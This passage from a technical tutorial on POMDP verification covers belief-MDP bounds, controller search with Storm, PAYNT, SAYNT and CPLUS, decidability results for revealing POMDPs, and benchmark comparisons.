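In the intruder example, cut-offs work even without a grid. Cutting off after the first reading gives a bound of 0.9, since V_MDP is 1 for both rooms and only the alarm can stop the intruder. Exploring the beliefs 3/4 and 1/4 and cutting off at the next ones lowers the bound to about 0.727. If Storm then explores belief 9/10, the probability of success after any further reading is at most 0.9, which the intruder already gets by entering, and the bound drops to 0.675 again.

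Cut-offs are effective here because every reading carries a risk, but Bork and colleagues warn that cut-offs have limited use on their own. In their nine-state model, an agent that sees the state is certain to succeed from both s5 and s6, so cutting off at a belief over these two states gives an estimate of 1, however little the agent knows. Cut-offs also do not exploit the convergence of a long sequence of beliefs, whereas a grid point near the limit can stand in for the whole tail of the sequence.

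### Lower bounds from policies

Interpolating between grid points does not give lower bounds, because convexity only guarantees that the value of a belief is at most the interpolated value. For the intruder, the even belief has value 0.675, although it is the average of two certainties that each have value 1. Storm instead computes lower bounds from concrete policies. Any policy that uses only observations gives a lower bound, and a memoryless one is easy to evaluate because it turns the POMDP into a random process of the same size. In 2020, Storm generated such policies heuristically by randomising over the actions that are optimal in the fully observed MDP.

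*Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) combines fixed policies with belief exploration. Storm explores part of the exact belief MDP and assigns each cut-off belief the success probability of a fixed policy from there. The intruder's policy "enter the left room" succeeds from one state and fails from the other, so its success probability at belief 3/4 is 0.75. With the corresponding policy for the right room also available, cutting off after one reading gives a lower bound of 0.675. This equals the upper bound, so it is the exact value.

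The 2022 paper also introduces belief clipping, which is meant for beliefs that converge slowly. In its running example, an agent tries to move from s0 to s1. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, but the agent can't observe whether it succeeded. A final action earns a reward of 1 in s1 and 0 in s0. After two attempts, the belief is 1/4 for s0 and 3/4 for s1. Clipping removes the 1/4 on s0, counts it as earning 0, and connects the remaining 3/4 to the belief that assigns probability 1 to s1, where the agent earns 1. This gives a lower bound of 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 3/4. After ten attempts, clipping would remove only 1/1024.

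In general, let δ(s) be the probability that clipping removes from state s, let Δ be the total removed, and let b̃ be the belief that remains after rescaling. If L(s) is the lowest success probability from s under any policy in the fully observed MDP, then

V(b) ≥ (1 − Δ) · V(b̃) + Σₛ δ(s) · L(s).

The bound holds because the agent can act as if its belief were b̃. With probability 1 − Δ this assumption is accurate and the agent earns V(b̃), and otherwise it still earns at least L(s). Storm uses a mixed-integer linear program, a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, to choose the b̃ from a set of candidates that makes Δ as small as possible.

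Clipping has not replaced plain cut-offs. Bork and colleagues report that clipping can tighten the bound, but on a network model with about 20,000 states it gave the same lower bound on the expected reward as plain cut-offs, 537, and took 98.5 seconds instead of 2.3. On most of their test models, the lower bound from plain cut-offs was already close to the upper bound, usually within 10%. On a network model with about 200,000 states, plain cut-offs gave a lower bound of 769 in 290 seconds, and the upper bound was 819.

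### Refining and repeating

William Lovejoy proposed the grid method in 1991. Norman, Parker and Zou brought it to PRISM in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015), and their fuller 2017 paper describes how PRISM produces both bounds. PRISM solves the grid approximation, derives a policy for the original POMDP from the solution, and evaluates that policy. If the gap between the bounds is too wide, the user picks a finer grid and reruns the analysis.

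Storm automated the refinement in 2020. It starts with resolution 3 by default. After each round it doubles the resolution for the observations whose beliefs lie furthest from their grid points, and explores some of the beliefs it had cut off. It concentrates on beliefs whose bounds are still far apart and that a nearly optimal policy from the previous round would reach, because a coarse approximation elsewhere has little effect on the result.

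Storm's new implementation was much faster than PRISM's. On the network model with about 20,000 states, using a grid of resolution 4, PRISM took 503 seconds to compute an upper bound of 559, while Storm took about 2 seconds to compute one of 560. Bork and colleagues attribute the speedup mostly to generating grid points on demand and to better engineering. On a fixed grid, cut-offs made no noticeable difference.

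The user can stop the refinement at any time and keep the latest bounds, which are valid even for models where the upper bounds never approach V.

### What Storm solved in 2020

Bork and colleagues gave each run an hour and 32 gigabytes of memory. Within these limits, Storm solved Crypt 6 exactly but left a wide gap between its bounds on the much smaller 470-state refuelling model.

Crypt 6 models a protocol in which cryptographers find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. Its belief MDP is finite and has about 20,000 states, fewer than the POMDP, so Storm could build all of it and solve it like any other MDP.

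The grid did badly on the same model, where the correct value is 0.2. Its upper bound was 0.84 at resolution 12 and 0.94 with automatic refinement. This may be because an observer who knows nothing about five candidates gives each a probability of 1/5, which is not a multiple of 1/12. Refinement starts at resolution 3 and keeps doubling, so its resolution is never a multiple of five either. In Crypt 4, which has three candidates, resolution 12 gives the exact answer of 0.33, whereas resolution 4, which cannot represent 1/3, gives 0.79.

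In the refuelling model, a robot crosses an 8 × 8 grid without seeing its own position. Its moves are unreliable and use energy, which it can replenish only at certain stations. The upper bound was 0.76 on a belief grid of resolution 4 and 0.75 after a minute of refinement. It had fallen to 0.58 and was still improving when memory ran out.

Refinement can give an exact answer even when the belief MDP is infinite. In a model with 6,553 states, a robot has to find out which rocks are worth collecting, and both sensing and collecting have a cost. Refinement proved that the lowest expected cost is exactly 20, because the beliefs that matter to the best policy form a small finite model. In a 17-state model of a robot with unreliable moves on a 4 × 4 grid, however, the best bounds on the expected cost were 6.18 and 6.31. Bork and colleagues conclude that the number of states or observations is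 "not at all a proxy for the difficulty of verification".

### Searching where the bounds disagree

Storm explores beliefs roughly in order of their distance from the start. Heuristic search value iteration is more selective, following one promising sequence of actions and observations at a time. Planning researchers had long used it for discounted problems. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Ho, Feather and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to reachability without discounting.

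They first checked whether a discounted planner would be adequate. On the 470-state refuelling model, the established planner SARSOP with a discount factor of 0.95 returned 0.184 for both bounds, although the true value is about 0.445. Its upper bound applies to the discounted reward and is not a valid bound on the reachability probability. A factor of 0.999 gave a much better result, about 0.438, after 339 seconds. With a factor even closer to 1, the search became ineffective and left bounds of 0.218 and 0.987.

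Ho and colleagues' algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for every belief. At each step it gives priority to actions with a high upper bound, since these could still be optimal, and to observations that are likely and lead to beliefs with a wide gap between the bounds. It adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried. After each run, it updates the bounds at the beliefs along the path. Each lower bound comes from a policy whose success probability is known from every state, so a better policy found at one belief can raise the lower bound at many others. Convexity similarly allows an improved upper bound at one belief to tighten the upper bounds at others.

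Without discounting, loops can prevent upper bounds from improving. Suppose an agent can wait without changing its belief, and its only other option succeeds with probability 0.3. The Bellman equation for this belief is x = max(x, 0.3). Its smallest solution is the correct value, 0.3, but x = 1 is also a solution, so an algorithm that starts with an upper bound of 1 never improves on it. Ho and colleagues therefore recompute the upper bounds from below at regular intervals. They keep the existing upper bounds only at the edge of the explored region, reset all others to their lower bounds, and iterate until the values stop rising. The result is the smallest solution for the explored region, which is still a valid upper bound.

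The lower bound provably converges to V if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The upper bound can be guaranteed to converge in special cases, such as when the belief MDP is finite, but on some models lowering it would require exploring infinitely many beliefs.

In tests limited to two hours and 32 gigabytes of memory, the algorithm brought the two bounds to within about 0.001 of each other on eight of eleven models. The table compares some of its results with those from 2020. Ho and colleagues did not test Crypt 6, and the 2020 tests did not include the largest refuelling model.

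| Model | States | Bork and colleagues, 2020 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation protocol | 125 | 0.12 (exact) | 0.125 |
| Refuelling, 6 × 6 grid | 208 | 0.67 (exact) | 0.672 |
| Refuelling, 8 × 8 grid | 470 | 0.45 to 0.58 | 0.445 to 0.446 |
| Drone avoiding an obstacle it sees only up close | 1,226 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.884 to 0.957 |
| Crypt 4 | 1,972 | 0.33 (exact) | 0.33 |
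| Refuelling, 20 × 20 grid | 6,834 | – | 0.328 to 0.999 |
| Crypt 6 | about 70,000 | 0.2 (exact) | – |

The new search needed only 20 seconds and about 3,700 beliefs to close the gap left in 2020 on the 470-state refuelling model. In the same comparison, Storm's upper-bound method explored 11 million beliefs and reached an upper bound of 0.509. The model had looked hard because that method filled its memory with beliefs that did not matter. A wide gap between bounds is therefore weak evidence that a model is hard in the sense of the undecidability proofs.

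The remaining gaps could be of the same kind, or they could be harder to close. On the drone model, the search ran for the full two hours and improved the upper bound by only 0.003 on the 2020 result. Ho and colleagues suspect that large loops make the upper bounds uninformative. Their starting policy is also poor, with a lower bound of 0 on most models. SAYNT, Andriushchenko and colleagues' program that combines belief exploration with a search for controllers, found a better drone policy, with a success probability of 0.890. It also found the best value on the 470-state refuelling model but kept running until the time limit, because it had no upper bound to show that it could stop.

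### A board game with stolen fruit

The Orchard game in the 2026 tutorial by Volk and colleagues can be used to measure how much worse players do when information is hidden. Four trees carry four pieces of fruit each, with a different kind on every tree. Players roll a six-sided die. Four faces show one kind of fruit each and let players pick that kind, the basket face lets them pick any fruit, and the raven face moves the raven one step closer. The only decision is what to pick when the die shows the basket, and a good rule is to take fruit from the fullest tree.

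Volk and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP by hiding how much fruit is left on each tree, so players see only which kinds are still available. This model has 22,469 states and 546 observations, and Storm's lower and upper bounds are both 0.63135. The value is the same as under full observation because the players can work out the state by counting what they have picked, so their belief never spreads over more than one state.

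In a second version, another player secretly steals a random selection of fruit before the game begins. There is less to pick, so the players win more often, but they can no longer work out which tree is fullest. The lower and upper bounds on their chance of winning are both 0.65986 to five decimal places, compared with 0.66574 under full observation. Not knowing what was stolen therefore lowers their chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points. Storm took considerably longer to check this POMDP than the MDP.

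This is probably because the players' belief about the theft can take only finitely many values. The theft happens only once, and afterwards the players see every roll and know every pick, so their belief depends only on how much of each fruit they have picked and which trees are empty. A thief who returned at random throughout the game would keep adding uncertainty.

### Goals that never end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language that can express goals beyond reaching a target once. For example, a patrol robot may have to keep visiting a station forever without ever entering a trap. Such goals are even harder than reachability in one respect, because no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy visits given states infinitely often with positive probability.

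Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, begin by asking whether the agent can achieve such a goal almost surely, which an algorithm can decide from the belief supports alone. Their method combines the POMDP with an automaton that tracks progress towards the goal. It then looks for winning supports, which are sets of states from which a single policy achieves the goal with probability 1, whichever of those states is the true one.

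The method then gives each belief a reward equal to the highest probability that the belief assigns to any one winning support. Suppose a belief assigns 0.4 to states where repeating action a wins and 0.3 to states where repeating action c wins. The reward is 0.4, not 0.7, because the agent cannot do both. A belief's reward is a proved lower bound on the probability of success from that belief. To find actions that lead to beliefs with high rewards, the method uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many futures and gradually favours the actions that do well. The agent can stop searching at any belief with a positive reward and switch to the corresponding winning policy.

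On a small test model, this gives a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.8. An earlier method, which assigns rewards as if the agent could see the state, computes a success probability of 1 for the same model, but its policy never succeeds.

The method also runs on larger models. The largest had 43,200 states after adding the automaton, and computing the rewards and planning each took about 190 seconds. On this model, the success probability was 1 for one goal and 0.000 for another, which requires the robot to reach a location once while avoiding traps.

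That zero is a failure of the search, because the task can be achieved with positive probability. On a version of the same grid, the planner found a policy that, with probability 0.058, visits the location infinitely often while avoiding traps. Any such run also reaches the location once, so the easier goal of reaching it once has a value of at least 0.058. On a smaller grid with 50 cells per side, the planner achieved 0.530 for the harder goal and only 0.334 for the easier one. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the easier goal's larger automaton, which makes the planner's search deeper. Without an upper bound, a user who saw only the 0.334 could not tell that a much better policy exists.

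## Searching for controllers with finite memory

PAYNT and several newer tools avoid the infinite belief MDP by choosing a finite-state controller, computing its exact value, and then searching for a better one. Computing the value of a given controller is routine, although finding the best policy is undecidable.

### Checking one controller

In memory state n, on observation z, a finite-state controller takes action γ(n, z) and moves to memory state δ(n, z). Once the controller is fixed, the pair (s, n) of system state and memory state determines the probability of everything that follows. These pairs form a Markov chain, which is a random process with no choices left, and its transition probabilities are

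P((s, n), (s′, n′)) = P(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

The Markov chain induced by a fixed finite-memory controller has at most one state for each pair of a POMDP state and a memory state. A model checker can compute the probability of reaching a target in polynomial time by solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per pair. It does not have to compute beliefs, because each state of the chain includes the true POMDP state, even though the controller cannot see it.

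Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, give the example of a robot on a grid with four columns and three rows. It starts at the left end of the middle row and must never enter a bad cell or leave the grid. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, and other cells have the same colour. A controller with four memory states moves right three times, and from then on goes up from grey cells and down from blue ones.

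The product of this grid and this controller has at most 48 pairs, plus a state for having left the grid. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729. If they do, the robot reaches the grey cell at the right end of the row, below a blue cell, and then moves between these two cells forever. If a move fails, the colour stays the same and the controller repeats the move. The robot therefore stays safe with probability at least 0.729.

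The equations do more work when the controller has a loop. Recall the intruder whose sensor points to the correct room with probability 3/4 and sets off an alarm with probability 0.1. Suppose he keeps using it until one room leads by two readings, and then enters that room. Three memory states are enough to record a lead of −1, 0 or 1. If the safe is in the left room and x₋₁, x₀ and x₁ are his chances of success when "left" leads by that many readings, then

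x₁ = 0.9 · (¾ + ¼ · x₀), x₀ = 0.9 · (¾ · x₁ + ¼ · x₋₁), x₋₁ = 0.9 · ¾ · x₀.

The solution has x₀ ≈ 0.654, and the right room gives the same value by symmetry, so three equations cover runs of every length. This controller is worse than using the sensor once, which succeeds with probability 0.675.

### How PAYNT rules out many controllers at once

Checking controllers one by one is feasible only for the smallest models. *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2022) uses a slippery version of the maze from the first section, in which moves fail with probability 0.1. The maze has four actions and six observations, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 deterministic memoryless controllers. With two memory states, there are eight choices of action and next memory state for each of the twelve combinations of memory state and observation, which gives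 8¹² controllers, about 69 billion. Finding the best deterministic controller of a fixed size is NP-complete.

PAYNT therefore evaluates whole families of controllers. For each family it builds a single MDP whose states are again pairs (s, n), and in each state it allows every choice that some controller in the family could make there. The policies of this MDP include every controller in the family, along with policies that act differently in two states with the same observation and the same n, which no controller can do. The best value in the MDP is therefore an upper bound for every controller in the family. If this bound does not exceed the best value found so far, PAYNT discards the whole family after solving one MDP.

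If the best MDP policy treats states with the same observation alike, it is the best controller in the family. Usually, though, it treats some of them differently. In the maze, for example, it goes right in one of the row cells between corridors and left in the other. PAYNT then splits the family into controllers that go right on the observation these cells share, controllers that go left, and controllers that do neither. Each smaller family has its own MDP and often a tighter bound. To choose where to split, PAYNT estimates how much each conflicting decision affects the value and how often it comes up.

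When one controller fails, PAYNT can also rule out others. Suppose the robot starts at the left end of the row, must reach the target with certainty, and has no option to go left at the right end. A controller that goes right all along the row gets stuck at the right end. Only its decisions on the first three observations matter for this failure, so every controller that makes the same three decisions fails too. If the other three observations have 3, 4 and 4 options, one check removes 48 controllers. In general, PAYNT looks for a small part of the Markov chain that guarantees failure even if everything outside it goes as well as possible.

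If a family contains no adequate controller, PAYNT adds memory where the MDP policy most needs different actions for the same observation. In the maze, it first adds a memory state for the row cells between corridors, and then one for the corridor cells, where the robot may have to go up or down. In the third round, PAYNT finds a controller that takes 7.17 steps on average, and adding more memory does not improve this result.

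Some of PAYNT's shortcuts can discard the best controller. By default, it skips options that look unpromising in the MDP and removes controllers that seem to differ only in the names of their memory states. On the 208-state refuelling model, the default search added eight memory states and reached a success probability of 0.63 in 2.6 seconds. A broader search through controllers with two memory states for every observation reached 0.67 but took 170 seconds. On the drone models, however, the shortcuts were essential because the complete search found no good controller. Other search methods fail on different problems. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) describes a satisfiability-based tool that solved 16 robust-synthesis benchmarks PAYNT could not, but failed on 16 others that PAYNT solved.

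### SAYNT: alternating search and exploration

Controller search works well on some models where belief exploration does poorly, and vice versa. *Search and Explore*, the 2023 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, illustrates this with two tiny POMDPs. In one, the belief MDP is infinite, but always taking the same action is optimal and reaches the target in four steps on average. PAYNT finds this controller in under a second, while Storm explores 1,000 beliefs and obtains a value of about 4.1 steps.

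The other POMDP has a belief MDP with only nine states, which Storm solves easily. The best controller needs three memory states, so PAYNT has to search a family of about 20 billion candidates. Pruning reduces the search to 545 model-checking runs. PAYNT finds the best controller after 105 runs and uses the other 440 to prove that no controller with three memory states does better.

The paper's program, SAYNT, alternates between the two methods. By default, it searches for controllers for 60 seconds and then explores beliefs for 10. Storm uses the controller from the search as the fixed policy for its cut-offs. If p(s, n) is the controller's success probability from state s and memory state n, the estimate for belief b is

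maxₙ Σₛ b(s) · p(s, n).

The agent follows the explored part of the belief MDP, then switches to the controller, starting in the memory state that best suits its current belief. The combined policy is also a finite-state controller, with the original controller's memory states plus one for each explored belief.

Belief exploration also helps guide PAYNT's next search, which first considers only the actions that Storm's policy takes on each observation. If that policy takes three actions on one observation, PAYNT allows three memory states there. With this guidance, the search on the second tiny POMDP found the best controller after 23 runs instead of 105, and the total number of runs fell by a factor of ten.

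In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the programs on 14 main benchmarks with a 15-minute limit. SAYNT's clearest success was on an artificial model with 2,741 states, built to be hard for both methods, where the aim is to minimise the expected number of steps. Storm's policy takes 18,870 steps on average, PAYNT's takes 8,223 and SAYNT's takes 4,805, which matches a separately computed bound and is therefore optimal. On the other benchmarks, SAYNT's improvement over the better of Storm and PAYNT ranged from negligible to more than 40%. SAYNT also used a quarter to a third as much memory as Storm. On the rock-collecting model, however, it took 235 seconds to find a policy that Storm found in 15 seconds using belief clipping.

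SAYNT returns two controllers, one from the search and one from belief exploration, and the smaller one is sometimes almost as good as the larger. On a model with 108 states, the controller from belief exploration had an expected reward of 511.32 and took about 7,700 table entries to store. The one from the search had an expected reward of 509.49 and took only 26 entries, which makes it much easier to inspect.

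It was unclear how much these results could be improved. On the refuelling model with a 20 × 20 grid, SAYNT raised the success probability to 0.24, from 0.15 with Storm and 0.02 with PAYNT, but the only upper bound available was 0.99. Ho and colleagues' search later reached 0.328, though with a two-hour time limit. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) reports that controllers extracted from neural networks beat SAYNT on most of the larger models tested.

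### Finite memory is enough for safety thresholds

Exceeding a reachability threshold never requires infinite memory, so the search can be restricted to finite-state controllers. A policy that exceeds the threshold does so within finitely many steps, and a controller can remember that many. This is less obvious for safety, because the agent has to keep avoiding the bad states forever, but Chakraborty and colleagues state the corresponding theorem: if some policy stays safe with probability strictly above α, so does some finite-state controller.

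To see why, suppose a policy stays safe with probability v > α. The probability that it is still safe after n steps approaches v as n grows, so for large n hardly any run that is still safe will fail later, and the remaining risk is tiny after most safe histories. A state can then have a substantial risk of later failure only if the agent's belief gives that state a tiny probability.

The controller now ignores these very unlikely states. Some policy must avoid the bad states with certainty from every remaining state. Otherwise, under any policy, at least one of these states would lead to a bad state within 2^N steps with probability at least p^(2^N), where N is the number of states in the POMDP and p is the smallest positive transition probability. This bound does not depend on n, and for large enough n the risk from each remaining state is below it.

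The controller can therefore follow the original policy for n steps and then switch to a policy that is certain to be safe from the states it has not ignored. The second policy only has to remember which of these states are still possible. There are finitely many histories of length n and finitely many sets of states, so the controller is finite. It loses a little probability on the ignored states and the few risky histories, but a large enough n makes this loss smaller than v − α. The threshold has to be strict to leave room for this loss.

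The published proof relies on a false lemma, which states that any run that stays safe forever almost surely reaches a belief from which safety is certain. Suppose an agent can only wait, and is equally likely to be in either of two rooms that look the same. One room is safe, and in the other a trapdoor opens with probability 1/2 at each step. While no trapdoor opens, the probability that the agent is in the dangerous room falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, but never reaches 0. The agent stays safe forever with probability 1/2, but it never reaches a belief from which safety is certain.

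The theorem itself is correct, and it follows from an earlier result. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto proved in *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (2019) that finite-state controllers can come arbitrarily close to the best long-run average reward in every POMDP. If the agent earns 1 per step until it enters a bad state and 0 afterwards, the average is 1 on a safe run and 0 on any other, so the expected average is the probability of staying safe.

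As with reachability, no computable function bounds how large the controller must be. Chatterjee and colleagues show that remembering a fixed number of recent observations is enough for average rewards when the agent observes nothing, but not in general, because an old observation may remain important indefinitely.

For some other goals, a search for finite controllers cannot succeed at all. Parity objectives, for example, can require an agent to visit some states infinitely often and others only finitely often. Chatterjee and colleagues point to POMDPs in which a policy with infinite memory achieves such a goal with probability 1, but every finite-state controller achieves it with probability 0.

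### CPLUS: learning a controller from a planner

PAYNT's families of controllers grow exponentially with the amount of memory, which makes large controllers hard to find. CPLUS, which Chakraborty and colleagues presented in May 2026, instead builds a controller from the recommendations of a planner called DESPOT. DESPOT samples possible futures from the current history and recommends one action. It gives no guarantee about the policy as a whole, but this is acceptable because CPLUS uses it only for suggestions.

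CPLUS turns these suggestions into a controller with a version of L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite-state machines by asking questions. CPLUS keeps a table with rows for several observation sequences and columns for several continuations. Each entry contains the actions DESPOT recommends during that continuation of the sequence. If two sequences have identical rows, CPLUS treats them as the same memory state. This is a guess, since a longer continuation might have revealed a difference.

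Storm then computes the controller's safety probability in the product Markov chain. If this probability exceeds the threshold, CPLUS returns the controller. Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of paths into bad states whose combined probability is high enough to violate the threshold. CPLUS compares the controller's actions along these paths with those DESPOT recommends. Where the actions differ, the controller has merged histories that should be separate, so CPLUS adds a column that distinguishes them and builds a new controller.

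On the small grid with a threshold of 0.7, the first controller has one memory state and always goes right. Storm finds a probability of 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 that four moves in a row succeed and take the robot off the grid, far more than the 0.3 that the threshold allows for failure. After three moves to the right, DESPOT recommends going up. A new column for longer continuations lets CPLUS distinguish the histories before and after the third move. The next controller is the one with four memory states described above, and Storm accepts it.

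If DESPOT chooses the same actions as the controller on all the failing paths, its policy also fails and CPLUS stops without finding a controller. Otherwise, CPLUS may run forever. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that CPLUS finishes with a correct controller if the planner follows a policy that has finite memory and meets the threshold with some margin. Because DESPOT discounts late failures, the theorem also requires a discount factor close enough to 1. In the experiments, they kept DESPOT's default of 0.95 and did not check whether this was close enough to 1 for each model. A poor discount factor can make the search fail, but Storm would still reject an unsafe controller because its check doesn't use discounting.

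For reachability, failing paths can be infinite, so CPLUS requires the agent to reach the target within a fixed number of steps. A controller that meets this bounded requirement also meets the original one.

The table shows some of the results, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. Storm spent up to 60 seconds of each run exploring additional beliefs, and its column gives the best value it found. The other columns give the number of memory states and the time needed to meet the threshold. For the random grids, they give the number of successes in five attempts and the average time.

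| Model | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | PAYNT | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20 × 20 grids | 0.2 | 5 of 5, 7.2 s | 5 of 5, 0.01 s | 0, 337 s |
| Random 20 × 20 grids | 0.5 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5, 0.01 s | 0, 337 s |
| Hallway, 16 states | 0.99 | 25 states, 78 s | 5 states, 1.4 s | 1.00, 0.01 s |
| Long hallway, 154 states | 0.99 | 53 states, 139 s | none found | 1.00, 1 s |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | 118 states, 45 s | none found | 0.85, 8 s |
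| Duplicate card, deck of 5 | 0.5 | none found | none found | 0.51, 93 s |
| Refuelling, 270 states | 0.5 | 3 states, 5.0 s | 1 state, 0.07 s | 0.72, 289 s |

On the random grids, a robot that cannot tell safe cells apart has to avoid holes forever. A memoryless controller is usually enough, which suits PAYNT. Storm explored millions of beliefs but found no policy with a positive safety probability, because the policies it uses after it stops exploring don't keep the robot safe.

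In the long hallway, the robot has to go right 50 times and then down. A deterministic controller has to count the moves, and PAYNT ran out of time. CPLUS learned a controller with 53 memory states in two rounds. Storm found a randomised policy that reaches the target with probability 1 without counting moves. Choosing at random can replace memory when the agent has unlimited time and mistakes are harmless.

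In the card games, the player has a limited number of steps to draw cards before guessing which card is missing from the deck or appears twice. CPLUS found controllers that PAYNT missed, but it scaled poorly with the number of observations because L* has to handle every possible next observation. Using Storm's policy instead of DESPOT's suggestions on the missing-card game cut the time from 45 to 16 seconds and the controller's size from 118 to 47 memory states.

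On every reported model where CPLUS met the threshold, PAYNT or Storm did too, often faster. The main advantage of CPLUS is that it can produce a compact controller where PAYNT finds none. In a duplicate-card game with eight cards and no step limit, CPLUS met a threshold of 0.2 with 68 memory states in 149 seconds. Storm took about as long and explored 9.2 million beliefs, and PAYNT found no controller.

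### When the search finds nothing better

A verified controller gives only a lower bound on the best achievable probability. If a robot must stay safe with probability above 0.7, a controller that achieves 0.729 is good enough, whether or not a better one exists.

PAYNT can sometimes prove more than a lower bound. A complete search of a family shows that the best controller found is optimal within that family, as in the example with 545 runs. Occasionally, the controller can be shown to be optimal among all policies. On a 17-state grid, PAYNT found a controller that succeeds with probability 0.93, which is also the maximum for an agent that sees the state, so no policy can beat it. This comparison cannot prove optimality when hidden information lowers the best achievable value.

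A defender who must rule out every attacker cannot rely on a failed search. Suppose the target in the long hallway is a vault, and the defender uses PAYNT to look for intruders who reach it with probability above 0.99. PAYNT would find none within ten minutes, even though an intruder who counts to 50 gets in.

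## Structural conditions that make the problem decidable or easier to approximate

The undecidability proof depends on coin flips that the agent never sees and on very small probabilities that build up over an unlimited number of steps. Models without these features can be much easier to analyse.

A useful test case is the Tiger problem, a textbook POMDP from 1994. A tiger is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The agent can listen as often as it likes, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. In the episodic version, opening a door ends the game, and the agent wins if the tiger is behind the other one. If k more signals have pointed left than right, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is

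0.85ᵏ / (0.85ᵏ + 0.15ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + (3/17)ᵏ).

This is 0.85 for k = 1, about 0.970 for k = 2 and 0.9945 for k = 3. It never reaches 1, so the belief MDP is infinite.

### Finitely many beliefs

A checker can exactly solve any model whose belief MDP is finite, such as an acyclic model. In an acyclic model with N states, any run that reaches the goal does so within N steps, so a checker can decide the threshold question in polynomial space.

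Deterministic POMDPs may have cycles, but the current state and the action fix both the next state and the observation, so all uncertainty comes from the initial belief. Mastermind is an example, because the secret code never changes and the feedback follows from the code and the guess. With six colours and four positions, the player starts with 1,296 equally likely codes and can only rule codes out. In general, after any history, each initial state has either been ruled out or led to one definite state, so there are at most (N + 1)ᴺ beliefs. For ten states, this bound is about 26 billion. Fijalkow and colleagues therefore describe the resulting MDP as finite but exponentially large.

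A constant delay also keeps the number of beliefs finite. If a controller sees each state three steps late, its belief depends only on the last state it saw and its three actions since then. With 100 states and four actions, there are at most 100 · 4³ = 6,400 beliefs.

### Learning the state again and again

*Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) studies POMDPs in which the agent's uncertainty regularly disappears. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent almost surely knows the exact state infinitely often. One example is a system that keeps resetting at random and signals each reset to the agent. A POMDP is strongly revealing if every transition can produce a signal that identifies the new state.

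One version of the Tiger problem is strongly revealing. Listening gives a correct hint with probability 0.80, gives a wrong hint with probability 0.15 and reveals the tiger's location with probability 0.05. An agent that listens until the location is revealed needs 20 attempts on average and is then certain to win. In the original problem, the reachability value is also 1, but no policy wins with probability 1.

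Weak revelation does not make the reachability value approximable. Any probabilistic automaton can be modified to return to its start with probability 1/2 after each letter, with a signal that announces the reset. The agent also gets an action that visibly ends the game, and it wins if the automaton is then in an accepting state. It can choose a word, start over after each reset, and end the game once it completes the word without a reset. The reachability value is therefore the automaton's best acceptance probability, which no algorithm can approximate. If every transition could also reveal the new state, the agent could keep trying until a signal showed it an accepting state. It would then win almost surely whenever the automaton accepts some word with positive probability, so the reachability value would no longer equal the best acceptance probability.

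Belly and colleagues use a similar construction for parity objectives, which give each state a number called its priority and require the highest priority visited infinitely often to be even. In weakly revealing POMDPs, belief supports are enough to decide whether a policy can achieve such an objective almost surely if the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, but the question is undecidable with priorities 1, 2 and 3. In their example, the agent has to win a gamble infinitely often and lose it only finitely often. If it first waits for n uneventful signals in a row, the gamble fails with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it waits for one signal in the first round, two in the second and so on, the failure probabilities sum to 1, so almost surely only finitely many gambles fail. A finite-state controller can't keep increasing the wait, and belief supports are the same however long the agent has waited.

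Strong revelation makes the question decidable for all parity objectives. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also allows an algorithm to approximate the best probability of success in exponential time. For reachability, the paper calls an action reliable if taking it does not lower the best achievable value, and every belief has such an action. An agent that picks reliable actions at random has a fixed minimum chance of learning, within a bounded number of steps, either that it has reached the target or that the target is out of reach. This limits the horizon the algorithm needs for a given precision, and the algorithm then computes the value for that horizon on a finite set of representative beliefs.

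The exponential time is partly unavoidable. Asadi and colleagues (2026) prove that approximating the best long-run average reward per step is EXPTIME-complete for strongly revealing POMDPs, even when any fixed error below 1/2 is allowed. They prove hardness by a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a policy can avoid bad states almost surely. The reduction adds transitions that reveal the state and others that reset the system, and it gives a reward of 1 per step until the system enters a bad state. If the agent can stay safe almost surely, the best average is 1. Otherwise, every restart risks entering a bad state, so the system eventually enters one under every policy and the average is 0. The paper is motivated by sensors that report either an exact value or nothing.

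These algorithms can also help with models outside the class. If we give the agent in an arbitrary POMDP a small probability r of learning the state after each step, the new value is an upper bound on the old one, because the agent can ignore the information. For example, an intruder without a sensor must choose the right one of two rooms, and each time he waits, he sets off an alarm with probability 0.1. His true value is 0.5, while full observation gives 1. With r = 0.05, waiting once and then choosing succeeds with probability 0.9 · (0.05 · 1 + 0.95 · 0.5) ≈ 0.47. Choosing immediately is still better, so the bound equals the true value of 0.5. But if waiting never sets off the alarm, he can wait until he learns the right room, and the bound is 1 for every positive r. The bound therefore does not always converge to the true value as r approaches 0.

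### When a known state stays known

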